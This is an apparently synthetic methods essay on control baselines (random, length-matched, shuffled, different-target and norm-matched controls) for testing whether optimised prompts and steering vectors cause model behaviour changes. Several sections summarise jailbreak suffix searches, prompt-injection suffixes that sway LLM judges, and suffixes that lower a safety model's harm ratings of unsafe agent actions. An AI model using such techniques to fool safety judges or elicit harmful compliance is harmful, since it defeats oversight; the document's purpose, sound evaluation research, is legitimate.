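# Control baselines for testing whether optimised prompts cause changes in model behaviour

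## What has to be shown, and which other explanations must be excluded

A language model's answer depends on everything in its input, including details that a human reader would overlook. Prompt optimisation exploits this dependence. A researcher uses a program to generate many candidate inputs, scores each one by how far it moves the model towards a target behaviour, and keeps the best. The target may be useful, such as more correct answers to arithmetic problems, or something the model's developers trained it not to do. Either way, researchers tend to conclude that the prompt causes the behaviour.

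Control baselines test whether an optimised prompt caused a change in behaviour by measuring the same model on inputs that lack the supposed cause. Without them, nobody can tell what the search contributed. A prompt may work because of what it contains, but it may also work because the model behaves differently when any text is added to the question, or because a search through hundreds of candidates will eventually find one that scores well by luck.

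### What a search produces

An optimised prompt is either text, a soft prompt or a steering vector. The search for a text prompt starts from an ordinary instruction, the seed prompt, and tries to improve it. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes one optimiser, GEPA, which takes a promising candidate from a pool, runs the model with it on a small batch of tasks, and has a second language model read the transcripts and write a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the batch, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. The final prompt is the candidate with the best validation score. Other searches work on single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the model's gradients to suggest which tokens to swap, tests the suggested swaps, and keeps the best. *Fast Adversarial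 Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) aims to speed up this method.

A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that the researcher places among the model's token embeddings, which are the vectors the model first converts tokens into. The soft prompt's vectors need not correspond to any token. Because they vary continuously, the search can adjust them directly, in small steps, in whatever direction raises the score.

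A steering vector is added later, inside the network. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where v is a direction of length one and α sets the strength. Researchers commonly find this direction by averaging the model's activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that show the opposite. *VSPO* (2026) builds its vectors this way and then picks the best layer on held-out data. Researchers usually try several layers and strengths and keep the best, so even a vector found by simple subtraction also involves a search, which is easy to overlook.

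### The causal claim as a comparison

To say that optimisation caused a change is to compare two situations: the model's behaviour under the optimised prompt, and its behaviour under a prompt that differs only in not having been optimised. Write B(opt) for the rate of the target behaviour under the optimised prompt and B(none) for the rate with nothing added. Write B(rand) for the average rate under random controls, which have the same form as the optimised prompt but which the researcher draws without regard to the target. Then

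B(opt) − B(none) = [B(opt) − B(rand)] + [B(rand) − B(none)].

A study without controls measures the total difference in behaviour between using the optimised prompt and using no prompt. This difference combines the effect of the optimised content, which is the subject of the causal claim, with the effect of making any arbitrary addition. The second effect need not be small. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The effect can also be negative. If arbitrary text distracts the model, a comparison with no prompt will understate the effect of the optimised content.

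Everything else in the comparison has to match, including how the outcome is measured. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a comparison that no sample size would make valid. Prompts can't be matched perfectly. A string of random tokens, for example, lacks grammar as well as optimisation, so researchers have to decide which differences could plausibly matter and match on those.

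### The precedent in image classifiers

Researchers compared optimised inputs with random ones before large language models existed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network misclassify it. For one network that read handwritten digits, these changes had an average standard deviation of 0.062, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and caused errors on 100% of test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 caused errors on 2.2%, compared with about 2% without noise.

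The 100% error rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search continued until the network misclassified each image. A fairer test used a second network, which the team trained on different images and left out of the search. With the crafted changes scaled up to size 0.1, it misclassified 43% of images, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single vector that would fool a classifier on most images, and compared it with random vectors of the same L2 norm (Euclidean length). At a norm of 2,000, their vector changed the label of 85% of validation images, compared with 10% for the random vectors.

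Geometry accounts for much of the gap. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the vulnerability of networks to their largely linear behaviour. In a linear model, a perturbation has an effect only through its component along one particular direction. A random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so it must be roughly √d times longer to have the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random vector would need a length of about 20,000 for most images, ten times that of their crafted vector.

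Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also drew a random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace, which they had built from the directions in which images most easily change label. It fooled the classifier on 38% of images. The strength of a random control therefore depends on where the researcher draws it from, and a well-chosen subspace can close a good part of the gap between random and optimised perturbations without any search for the best direction. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that crafted and random failures are not separate phenomena. In a linear model, the error rate under noise determines the distance to the nearest error. The image classifiers in that study came close to the same relation, so their nearest errors were about as close as their error rates under noise would predict.

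### Five rival explanations

Small random noise had almost no effect in the image experiments, but random input to a language model can work about as well as an optimised prompt. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used strings of random tokens as separators in classification prompts, on nine tasks and eight models. The random strings performed within 1% of prompts from earlier optimisation methods, and a randomly drawn string had, on average, a better than 40% chance of beating a human-written separator. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports that random soft prompts match trained ones on mathematics benchmarks in several settings. An experiment must therefore exclude the possibility that anything added to the input would have had the same effect. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested for this with placebos, in a study of whether small code models can learn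 to repair their own errors. The placebo did at least as well as the learned content, whether the content was supplied through the prompt or through the model's weights. This evidence is limited, because each comparison had only six to eight cases in which the placebo and the learned content gave different results.

Random vectors can fool image classifiers if they are large enough. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a smaller repeat of the universal-perturbation experiment, a random vector of norm 10,000 fooled the classifier on 40% of images, as many as a crafted vector of norm 2,000. An optimised vector whose magnitude is unconstrained may therefore get its effect from magnitude alone, and a control with a smaller vector would not reveal this. Length is the analogue of magnitude for text. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of equal length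 as a control for any study that credits a change in a model's internal representations to the worked examples in its prompt. This control requires one extra pass through the model per test item.

A study must also rule out luck. A guesser on a two-way classification test with 100 examples scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the best of ten such guessers will score 57% or 58%. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) proposes comparing the best of ten prompts with this higher baseline, and reports that more than 20% of the results that beat ordinary chance in its experiments did not beat it. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found the same problem with optimised prompts for detecting toxic comments. Measured by accuracy on whichever group of comments fared worst, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points over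 the seed prompt, while the best of 36 prompts with no real advantage would gain 2.7 on average. Luck can also raise the success rate when a study makes many attempts on each request and counts any success. Repeated sampling of an unaltered request can therefore rival elaborate attacks.

A prompt can also overfit the inputs used in the search. Unlike a lucky score, the improvement on those inputs is real and repeatable, but it doesn't carry over to others. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) shows this with GPT-5 on a legal classification task. The number of correct answers on 64 test items rose from 44 to 47 when the optimiser never saw those items, and to 61 when it received them as feedback. One way this can happen, described in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), is that an optimiser allowed to add examples to a prompt copies them from the data used to score candidates.

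The remaining alternative explanation is measurement error. An optimised prompt may break the output, and a score may count the breakage as the behaviour of interest. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, found that optimised prompts seemed to make models worse at giving valid citations, by 10.7 to 41.6 points on one benchmark, but most of this drop was an artefact. The new prompts led the models to reason before answering, and a 200-token limit cut off between 13.9% and 47.0% of responses before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the loss in content stayed below one point. Chouldechova and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which garbled suffixes provoke confused replies that an automatic judge counts as successes.

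Each rival calls for its own control.

| Rival explanation | Control that removes it |
|---|---|
| Anything added to the input would do it | Random control of the same form, in the same position |
| Anything of that size would do it | Norm-matched random vector, or random text with the same number of tokens |
| Many tries and a lucky pick | Random search with the same budget and the same rule for picking or counting successes; a significance test that allows for the picking |
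| Fit to the inputs used in the search | Held-out data that played no part in the search or the final choice |
| Outputs merely disrupted or misjudged | Separate count of broken outputs; a check of the judge's errors under both the optimised and the control prompts |

Each row needs its own control, because a control that rules out one explanation can leave another open. If a researcher draws only one norm-matched vector and compares it with the best of a thousand optimised candidates, the best candidate may still have won by luck. Testing on held-out data will expose a prompt that merely fits the search inputs, but a prompt that works on new inputs may still work only because it is long.

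### Three claims of rising strength

How many of these controls a study needs depends on what it wants to say. There are three things it might say, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The prompt changes the model's behaviour.
2. The prompt changes it more than a random prompt of the same form and size does.
3. Directed search finds better prompts than undirected search with the same budget.

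A researcher who only wants to know whether a model can fail in a certain way may need just one genuine failure, and then it is enough to show that the prompt changed the model's behaviour. Attributing the change to the prompt's content requires a comparison with random prompts, and recommending an optimiser requires a comparison between searches.

Comparing an optimised prompt with no prompt can show only that the model's behaviour changed, and even that requires care because a model's answers can vary between identical runs. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, rerunning an unchanged prompt altered 1 of 42 outcomes. In a run from a different seed prompt, an edited prompt altered ten, improving six and worsening four. The edit surely changed the model's behaviour, but it is much less clear whether it improved anything.

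A no-prompt comparison cannot isolate the cause of a change in behaviour because the two conditions differ in too many ways at once. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a bare question as its reference condition. A prompt that requests citations differs from a bare question in making any additional request at all. It also tends to produce a longer answer, which has more room for citations, including false ones. The study therefore adds a condition that asks for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Only the contrast with that condition isolates the effect of requesting citations.

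Ciosek and colleagues give a clear example of optimised prompts beating random ones. On one set of harmful requests, suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B 49.4% of the time, compared with 5.9% for random suffixes of the same length, so arbitrary text clearly does not explain the Qwen result. Against Llama-2-7B the rates were 17.2% and 8.1%, so random suffixes succeeded nearly half as often as optimised ones. But the random condition drew only one suffix per request and did not score candidates. Ciosek and colleagues point out that this is not the same as running the search with random proposals.

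The distinction matters because random prompts differ in real quality. If their true success rates follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand will lie more than three standard deviations above the average, and it will keep that advantage on new data. The advantage comes from drawing a thousand prompts, since nothing directed the search.

The strongest claim requires both searches to have the same budget and the same way of picking a winner. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) applies this design to model weights instead of prompts. Its directed method and its random search explore the same space and differ only in how they choose the next candidate, so any difference in outcome comes from that choice. With one model of 1.5 billion parameters, the directed method scored higher than random search on the data used for selection (63.75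 against 61.80) but lower on the test (40.43 against 42.23). The directed method did better in other settings.

*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* reports that beam search, which keeps the best few candidates at each step, consistently beat a random walk on development data. The beam search ran for two steps and the random walk for five. On test data, noisy scoring reduced the differences. These results are weak evidence for directed search.

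## Choosing controls for optimised text

Text has no single measure of size comparable to a vector's length. Two strings with the same number of tokens can differ in how common the tokens are, how naturally they follow one another and where they appear in the input. A control text can match an optimised prompt in only some of these respects.

The table lists seven controls, roughly from the mildest to the strictest.

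| Control | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | The question and the model | Any addition might have the same effect |
| Neutral text of equal length | Token count and position | The model may be reacting to strange text |
| Random tokens | Token count, position and lack of grammar | Optimised prompts may use commoner or more relevant tokens |
| Text sampled from a language model | Token count, position and, with care, perplexity | Topic and vocabulary may matter |
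| The optimised tokens, shuffled | The tokens themselves | Order matters, or only the last token does |
| A plain human-written instruction | The aim | Length and style differ |
| Text optimised for a different target | Everything the search does to text, whatever its aim | The two targets may overlap |

### What counts as the same size

Token count is the simplest property to match, but it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and different models use different ones. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) therefore checks its matched texts separately for each model. Nonsense words with the same visible shape as the originals may not have the same number of tokens, so matching shape is not enough. A researcher who uses random tokens needs to count them again after converting them to text, because neighbouring fragments may merge when the model reads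 that text back in.

A control should be as long as the optimised text, because longer prompts can have larger effects. In *LARGO*, Li, Wang and Mao (2025) searched for text that makes chat models comply with harmful requests. Their success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 13% with 50 added tokens to 65% with 300. Longer text gives the search more tokens to optimise, but it might also work better simply because it is longer, and only testing random text of each length could separate the two effects. If an exact match is impractical, the control should be the longer text. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), for example, all six versions of the generic control prompt were longer than the average prompt about a specific persuasion strategy.

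The control should also go in the same position, with the same separator before it and the same text after it. The final token needs particular care. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) studied ten-token optimised prompts, each of which made a model continue with a chosen text. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, but the last token almost never did.

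Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair draw from 50 options. To match it, a researcher can sample text from a language model at a raised temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and keep only the samples whose perplexity is close to that of the optimised prompt. The same model should score both texts, with the same question in front of them.

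Most tokens in a model's vocabulary are rare, so a control drawn uniformly from the vocabulary will consist mostly of rare tokens. A researcher can instead replace each optimised token with another of similar frequency, or draw from a pool of prompts that the same optimiser produced for other purposes. The pool also preserves patterns typical of the optimiser's output. In the prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied, 28% of tokens were non-linguistic, such as digits, punctuation and fragments of code.

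Some tokens in optimised prompts do nothing, because optimisers usually work with a fixed number of tokens and have to fill every slot. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete about 20% of the tokens without changing the output. *Mask-GCG* (2025) pruned suffixes found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The median perplexity of 600 suffixes fell from 4,584 to 3,486, and their success rates stayed about the same. It makes sense to prune an optimised prompt before building controls for it, since otherwise the controls will match its padding.

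### Why neutral text is too mild

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each of several fixed answers instead of writing text. For each of nine datasets, they searched for one suffix that would turn correct "yes" answers into "no", scoring the candidates on ten documents. They then added each suffix to documents not used in the search. The suffixes flipped 114 of 264 answers (43%), with rates between 10% and 67% on individual datasets. No answers flipped when they added a neutral note instead, or when they added nothing.

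However, the neutral note had only four words, while the suffixes had 10 to 27 tokens, so this comparison doesn't rule out length as the cause. Another experiment in the same study does rule it out for a different task, in which Jev rated the harmfulness of an AI agent's actions from 0 to 4. The suffixes lowered the average rating of unsafe actions by 0.37 on one benchmark and 0.65 on another, while neutral filler of the same length in the same place changed the average by at most 0.01.

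Neutral text often has little effect. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested whether misleading paragraphs could make models answer questions about images wrongly. Neutral paragraphs of matched length left accuracy close to 100%, while a single persuasive paragraph caused a much larger drop. This is good evidence that length did not cause the larger drop. The neutral paragraphs were a fair control because the persuasive ones were also ordinary prose.

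Many optimised prompts do not read like ordinary prose. Li and colleagues found that suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient had average perplexities of about 3,000 to 4,600 under GPT-2. Their own method produces fluent suffixes, with averages between 26 and 65. If any gibberish would change a model's behaviour, a researcher who compares a gibberish optimised prompt only with fluent sentences will wrongly attribute the change to the search.

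### Why random tokens can be too strange

Random tokens are a poor control for optimised suffixes because their perplexity is too high. If each token is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens, the expected value of −log p is at least log V, whatever probabilities the model assigns. A long random string therefore typically has a perplexity of at least V. For GPT-2, V is about 50,000, which is more than ten times the perplexity of the optimised suffixes.

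Random tokens can be too strict or too lenient a control, depending on the target behaviour. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that random perturbations lowered accuracy in all seven models it tested, by 7% to 36% of the original level, although one of the drops was not statistically significant. Random tokens are therefore a lenient control when the target is more correct answers, because even a useless prompt may beat them by lowering accuracy less, but a strict one when the target is errors, because random tokens also cause errors.

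*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a demanding random control. Its attack replaces tokens in a passage to make the passage as hard as possible for the model to predict, and its control puts a random token in each position that the attack changed. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's average loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rose from 3.9 to 11.0 under the attack and to 8.5 under the control, so random replacement accounted for nearly two thirds of the rise. The attack still did more damage than the control on all six models, and because the positions matched, Chan and colleagues could attribute the difference to the choice of replacement tokens. But they drew the control tokens uniformly, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of token frequency from that of the tokens' other properties.

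Random text had much less effect than optimised suffixes in an experiment on language models that act as judges. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) tested two small models that chose the better of two answers, with a suffix added to one answer to make the judge prefer it. Optimised suffixes changed the verdict in 31.2% of cases with one judge and 32.4% with the other, while random text of the same length changed it in 1.2% and 1.5%. Adding arbitrary text therefore explains very little of this attack's success.

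"Random" can mean several things, so it helps to check how a study built its control. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) draws ten tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, excluding special tokens. This is sensible because special tokens can mark where a message begins or ends and might change how the model reads everything else. *Spurious Prompts* (2026), which tests whether irrelevant prompts can steer models, uses gibberish prompts in one test. The printed example mixes nonsense with readable instructions, including one to give only the letter of the chosen option. If such a prompt improves accuracy, the readable part may be the reason.

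### Subtracting the effect of length

A random control also gives an estimate of how much of a measured change comes from length. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* used it this way to investigate why worked examples help some models and hurt others. One explanation is that the examples distort the model's internal representation of the question, in which case models whose representations move further should benefit less. The study measured this movement as

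shift = 1 − cos(h₀, h₁),

where h₀ and h₁ are the model's activations at the point where it gives its answer, without and with the added text. It computed the shift once for the examples and once for random text of the same length, and took the difference as the effect of the examples' content.

Random text produced between 11% and 79% as much shift as the examples, depending on the model. The share was highest for Llama 3.3 70B, where the examples produced a shift of 0.319 and random text produced 0.252. Before the random-text shift was subtracted, the size of the shift hardly predicted how much a model benefited from examples (r = 0.20 across ten models). After subtraction, models with larger remaining shifts tended to benefit more (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043), which is the opposite of what the distortion explanation predicts.

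This result is suggestive at best. Leaving out one model lowers the correlation to 0.50, and on a second task the correlation was 0.59 (p = 0.074). The subtraction also assumes that the two shifts lie along the same line, but random text may push the activations in quite a different direction. The paper acknowledges that the random text differed from real examples in syntax and token distribution, so part of the apparent effect of length may be a reaction to gibberish. Fluent, irrelevant text of the same length would be a useful additional control.

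### Sampling the control from a language model

When a language model helps to write the optimised prompt, it can write the control too. Li and colleagues optimise a sequence of vectors, then have the target model put it into words, which become the suffix. If the suffix fails, they convert it back into vectors and repeat the process. The suffixes often read like harmless paragraphs on unrelated subjects, so any such paragraph might confuse the model into complying. To test this, Li and colleagues had the model put random vectors into words in the same way.

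| Model | Optimised: success | Random: success | Optimised: perplexity | Random: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.0% | 2.0% | 65 | 179 |
| Llama-2-13B | 51.0% | 2.5% | 26 | 254 |
| Phi-3-4B | 79.0% | 5.5% | 54 | 537 |

This is a good design because the same model wrote both texts by the same procedure. However, the random paragraphs had three to ten times the perplexity of the optimised ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the optimised vectors are more meaningful to the model. Sampling random paragraphs until the perplexities matched would have shown whether more fluent ones worked better. The search could also test up to 15 suffixes on each request, and changing the control text would not remove that advantage.

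### Shuffling and editing the optimised text

Shuffling the optimised tokens keeps their frequencies exactly the same. In the experiment on judges, shuffled suffixes changed 2.8% and 3.1% of verdicts. Of the 31.2 percentage points for the first judge, random text accounts for 1.2, having the right tokens in the wrong order adds 1.6, and the other 28.4 require the right order. Maloyan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the small gap between random and shuffled text may be noise, but the large gap between shuffled and optimised text is hard to explain that way.

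Liu and colleagues ran a more detailed version of this test. They gave the original suffixes a fresh trial, in which 122 of the 264 answers flipped, and compared them with edited versions:

| Version of the suffix | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Original | 46% |
| Tokens shuffled | 0% |
| Word for the negative answer deleted | 0% |
| Word for the negative answer alone | 0% |
| That word replaced by its opposite | 3% |
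| A word that requests nothing deleted | 4% |

The edited suffixes kept most of the original words, and the shuffled ones kept all of them, so neither strangeness nor the choice of words can explain the 46%. Although the averages were low, replacing the negative word with its opposite still gave a flip rate of 27% on one dataset, and deleting the word that requests nothing gave 27% on another. Neither edit flipped any answers on the other datasets where it applied. The shuffled result comes from only one random order per suffix.

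Shuffling a prompt changes the order of its tokens and usually also changes which one comes last. The last token mattered a lot in the prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied, so a shuffled prompt might fail only because its last token changed. A second shuffle that keeps the last token in place would separate this effect from the effect of reordering the other tokens. The problem may be smaller in chat models, which add formatting tokens between the user's text and the answer.

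Shuffling works best as a control for prompts that are already ungrammatical. Shuffling fluent prose removes its grammar and low perplexity along with its meaning, so if the shuffled version fails, it is hard to tell which loss mattered.

### Comparing with a plain instruction

An optimised prompt may just be an indirect way of asking for a behaviour, so the obvious control is a plain instruction, written by a person, that asks for it directly. If the plain instruction works equally well, the content of the optimised prompt may still cause the change in the model's behaviour, but no search was needed to produce that change.

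In the experiment on judges, hand-written suffixes changed 5.1% and 5.4% of verdicts. Random and shuffled text changed fewer, and the optimised suffixes changed far more. Against Jev, five standard hand-written instructions flipped none of the 264 answers. In separate tests on emails, Liu and colleagues paired some of the instructions with controls that contained an answer word but didn't ask for it. Comparing the two can separate the effect of asking for an answer from the effect of mentioning it.

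Weak instructions make this control easy to beat, so the comparisons should also include the seed prompt. Liu and colleagues' seed for the nine datasets flipped none of the 264 answers by itself, although they wrote it after studying what earlier searches produced, which should have made it strong. On the agent benchmarks, however, the seeds lowered the ratings by 0.13 and 0.28, compared with 0.37 and 0.65 for the optimised suffixes. More than a third of the effect therefore came from text that a person wrote before the search began. Comparing the suffixes only with neutral filler would not have shown this, because the filler had almost no effect.

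People usually write shorter instructions than optimisers do, and repeating a human-written instruction is a simple way to match their length. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) took a similar approach in a study of models persuading other models, replacing the persuader's reasoning with its conclusion, repeated until the token counts matched. The paper concluded that length and repetition accounted for a substantial part of the persuasive gain previously credited to reasoning.

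*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) compares optimised suffixes with a graded set of alternatives: random characters or words, irrelevant facts, instructions about formatting, and forceful demands for either a harmless opening, such as a greeting, or compliance with a harmful request. The study measured how much each suffix contributed to the model's internal state just before it answered. The optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any alternative. The demand for a greeting is a particularly useful control because it is as insistent as the demand for compliance but has a different aim.

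### Optimising for a different target

The strictest control is a prompt found by rerunning the whole search with a different target. This prompt will have the same length, odd vocabulary and tendency to exploit the model's weaknesses, so if the original prompt still does better on its own target, the difference should come from having been optimised for that target. For this to hold, both searches need the same seed, candidate words, budget and rule for choosing a winner. The researcher should then measure both prompts on both targets.

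*FlipJev* contains such an experiment. Jev can answer the same question in two formats, either by judging whether a statement is true or by choosing between named options, and Liu and colleagues ran a separate search against each. These are the pooled results for two of the datasets:

| Search aimed at | True-or-false answers flipped | Named-option answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false format | 72% | 0% |
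| Named-option format | 3% | 37% |

Each suffix mainly affected the format it was optimised for. General disruption could not produce this pattern, because each suffix would then affect both formats. The pattern disappeared on a third dataset, where the suffix optimised for the named-option format flipped 83% of answers in that format and 80% in the other. Both searches also pushed Jev towards the same wrong answer, "no", so the experiment tests whether a suffix is specific to an answer format. A search for an unrelated answer would be a stronger test of whether a suffix is specific to its target.

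Overlapping targets are a common problem with different-target controls. Maloyan and colleagues ran another search for suffixes that would make the judge's written justification more favourable, and these suffixes changed 15.2% and 16.7% of verdicts. The search also rewarded candidates for winning the verdict, so it cannot serve as a different-target control or show that optimised text changes verdicts whatever its target.

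When each input has its own optimised prompt, swapping the prompts between inputs is a test that takes less compute. *Form, Not Content?* did something similar by giving its code models information about errors from the wrong task. It also used a placebo that kept the prompt's layout but removed the relevant content. The real content had to beat no intervention first, and then the placebo. The models solved 12 of 40 hard programming problems with the placebo and 10 with the real content.

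Swapping tests whether a prompt is specific to its input, not whether it is specific to its target. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised 1,200 suffixes, each for a single harmful request, and most of them also worked on more than 2% of a set of 741 requests. The strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A swapped suffix of this kind is a poor placebo because it still pushes the model towards compliance.

A second search can cost as much as the first, which is an obstacle for large models but a minor expense for cheap ones. Liu and colleagues spent $2.95 on the searches against the named-option format and $1.10 on the shuffled and edited suffixes.

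## Matching the size of steering vectors

Steering vectors are easier to match than text, because a random control can have exactly the same L2 norm. To build one for a steering vector v, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Draw a vector z whose entries are independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each dimension of the model's activations.
2. Rescale it to the length of v, which gives v_rand = ‖v‖ · z/‖z‖.
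3. Add v_rand at the same layer and token positions as v, with the same strength α, the same inputs and the same settings for generating text.

One easy mistake is to give the random vector a length of one when the steering vector is longer. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) uses random vectors of length one in one comparison and random vectors rescaled to match the steering vectors in another. On mathematics problems in 12 languages, the steering vectors scored 65.87 on average and the rescaled random vectors 62.43. The steering vectors scored higher in ten of the languages.

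*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) follows the three steps closely. The study takes a language model's activations at the final answer, with and without a written chain of reasoning before it, and averages the difference. It then adds this "reasoning vector" to a model that also processes images. These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks:

| Model | No vector | Random vector, same norm | Reasoning vector |
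|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.6% | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 67.8% | 66.1% | 69.0% |

Random vectors produced no gain in either model, so the size of the added vector does not explain the improvement. In InternVL2.5 they lowered accuracy, mostly on one benchmark, where it fell from 65.6% to 58.4%. The reasoning vector therefore beat the random one by 2.9 points, but it beat the model with no added vector by only 1.2 points. Reporting only the comparison with random vectors would more than double the apparent benefit, so it is best to report results for the reasoning vector, the random vector and no vector.

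The random vectors were also at a slight disadvantage because the study used them at the layer where the reasoning vector had worked best on 100 development examples. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* notes that searching over layers, strengths and positions can partly adapt even random directions to a task.

### Why equal length can be a weak match

In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is almost perpendicular to a fixed direction, which is also why image classifiers are robust to small random noise. The cosine between the two has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

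*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured these cosines for 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B and found a standard deviation of 0.0141, as the formula predicts for about 5,000 dimensions. Drawing more vectors hardly helps to find one close to the steering vector, since the highest cosine among a thousand draws in 4,096 dimensions would typically be only 0.05.

Almost any vector with some relation to the target behaviour can beat a random one of equal length. Luo and colleagues tested 960 random directions from three families, including some close to their steering vector, and scaled each one to disturb the model's output equally. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector produced 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 produced 85%. Beating a random vector therefore shows that the direction matters, but many other directions might have passed the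 same test. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the three families differ in more than their cosines.

Equal length can also be a weak match because a model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A random vector spreads its length evenly over all directions, so much of it goes into ones the model hardly uses. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the most responsive directions tested changed the output up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones.

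### Controls that resemble real activations

A better control draws its direction from the same distribution as the model's own activations. There are three common choices, and the researcher rescales each to the norm of the steering vector:

| Control | Direction before rescaling | What it shares with real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Independent normal numbers, so that every direction is equally likely | Only the number of dimensions |
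| Covariance-matched | The difference between two draws from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations | How much activations vary in each direction, and which dimensions vary together |
| Difference of real activations | The difference between activations recorded on two unrelated texts | All of the above, plus clusters and other structure that a normal distribution lacks |

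The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion, as *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally with one direction per concept. The result never matches the original activation exactly. Wes Gurnee had found that these errors changed GPT-2's predictions much more than isotropic noise of the same length, and called them pathological.

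Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison with all three controls. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities before and after the change. Covariance-matched directions and differences of real activations both disturbed the output much more than isotropic noise did. At layer 6, the autoencoder errors had nearly the same effect as covariance-matched directions of equal length, so they no longer looked abnormal. The agreement was looser at some other layers.

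In the same experiment, every dictionary direction that Lee and Heimersheim tested changed the output more than isotropic noise did. Compared with the covariance-matched control, some directions had more effect and others less, depending on the autoencoder. For steering, this means that comparing a direction only with isotropic noise can make it seem especially important to the model when the stricter control would not support that claim.

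Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier control, which moved the current activation x towards a randomly chosen target, along x_target − x. This direction contains −x, so moving along it erases part of what the model had computed. Such directions changed the output more than directions made from two unrelated activations. A steering vector doesn't normally subtract the current activation, so its control shouldn't either.

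The evidence is less clear on whether real differences make a stricter control than covariance-matched draws. Lee and Heimersheim found almost no difference between the two at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) perturbed the same model at layer 1. Later activations changed abruptly after an average of 41 steps towards a real activation, compared with 52 towards a covariance-matched point. However, both directions were calculated by subtracting the current activation. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) avoids this problem and still reports greater sensitivity to real differences from layer 3 onwards. It measured the response to very small changes, while Lee and Heimersheim used changes of up to 101 units, which is longer than the average distance between two activations. Real differences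 are the safer choice because they need no assumption about the distribution and take no more work to collect.

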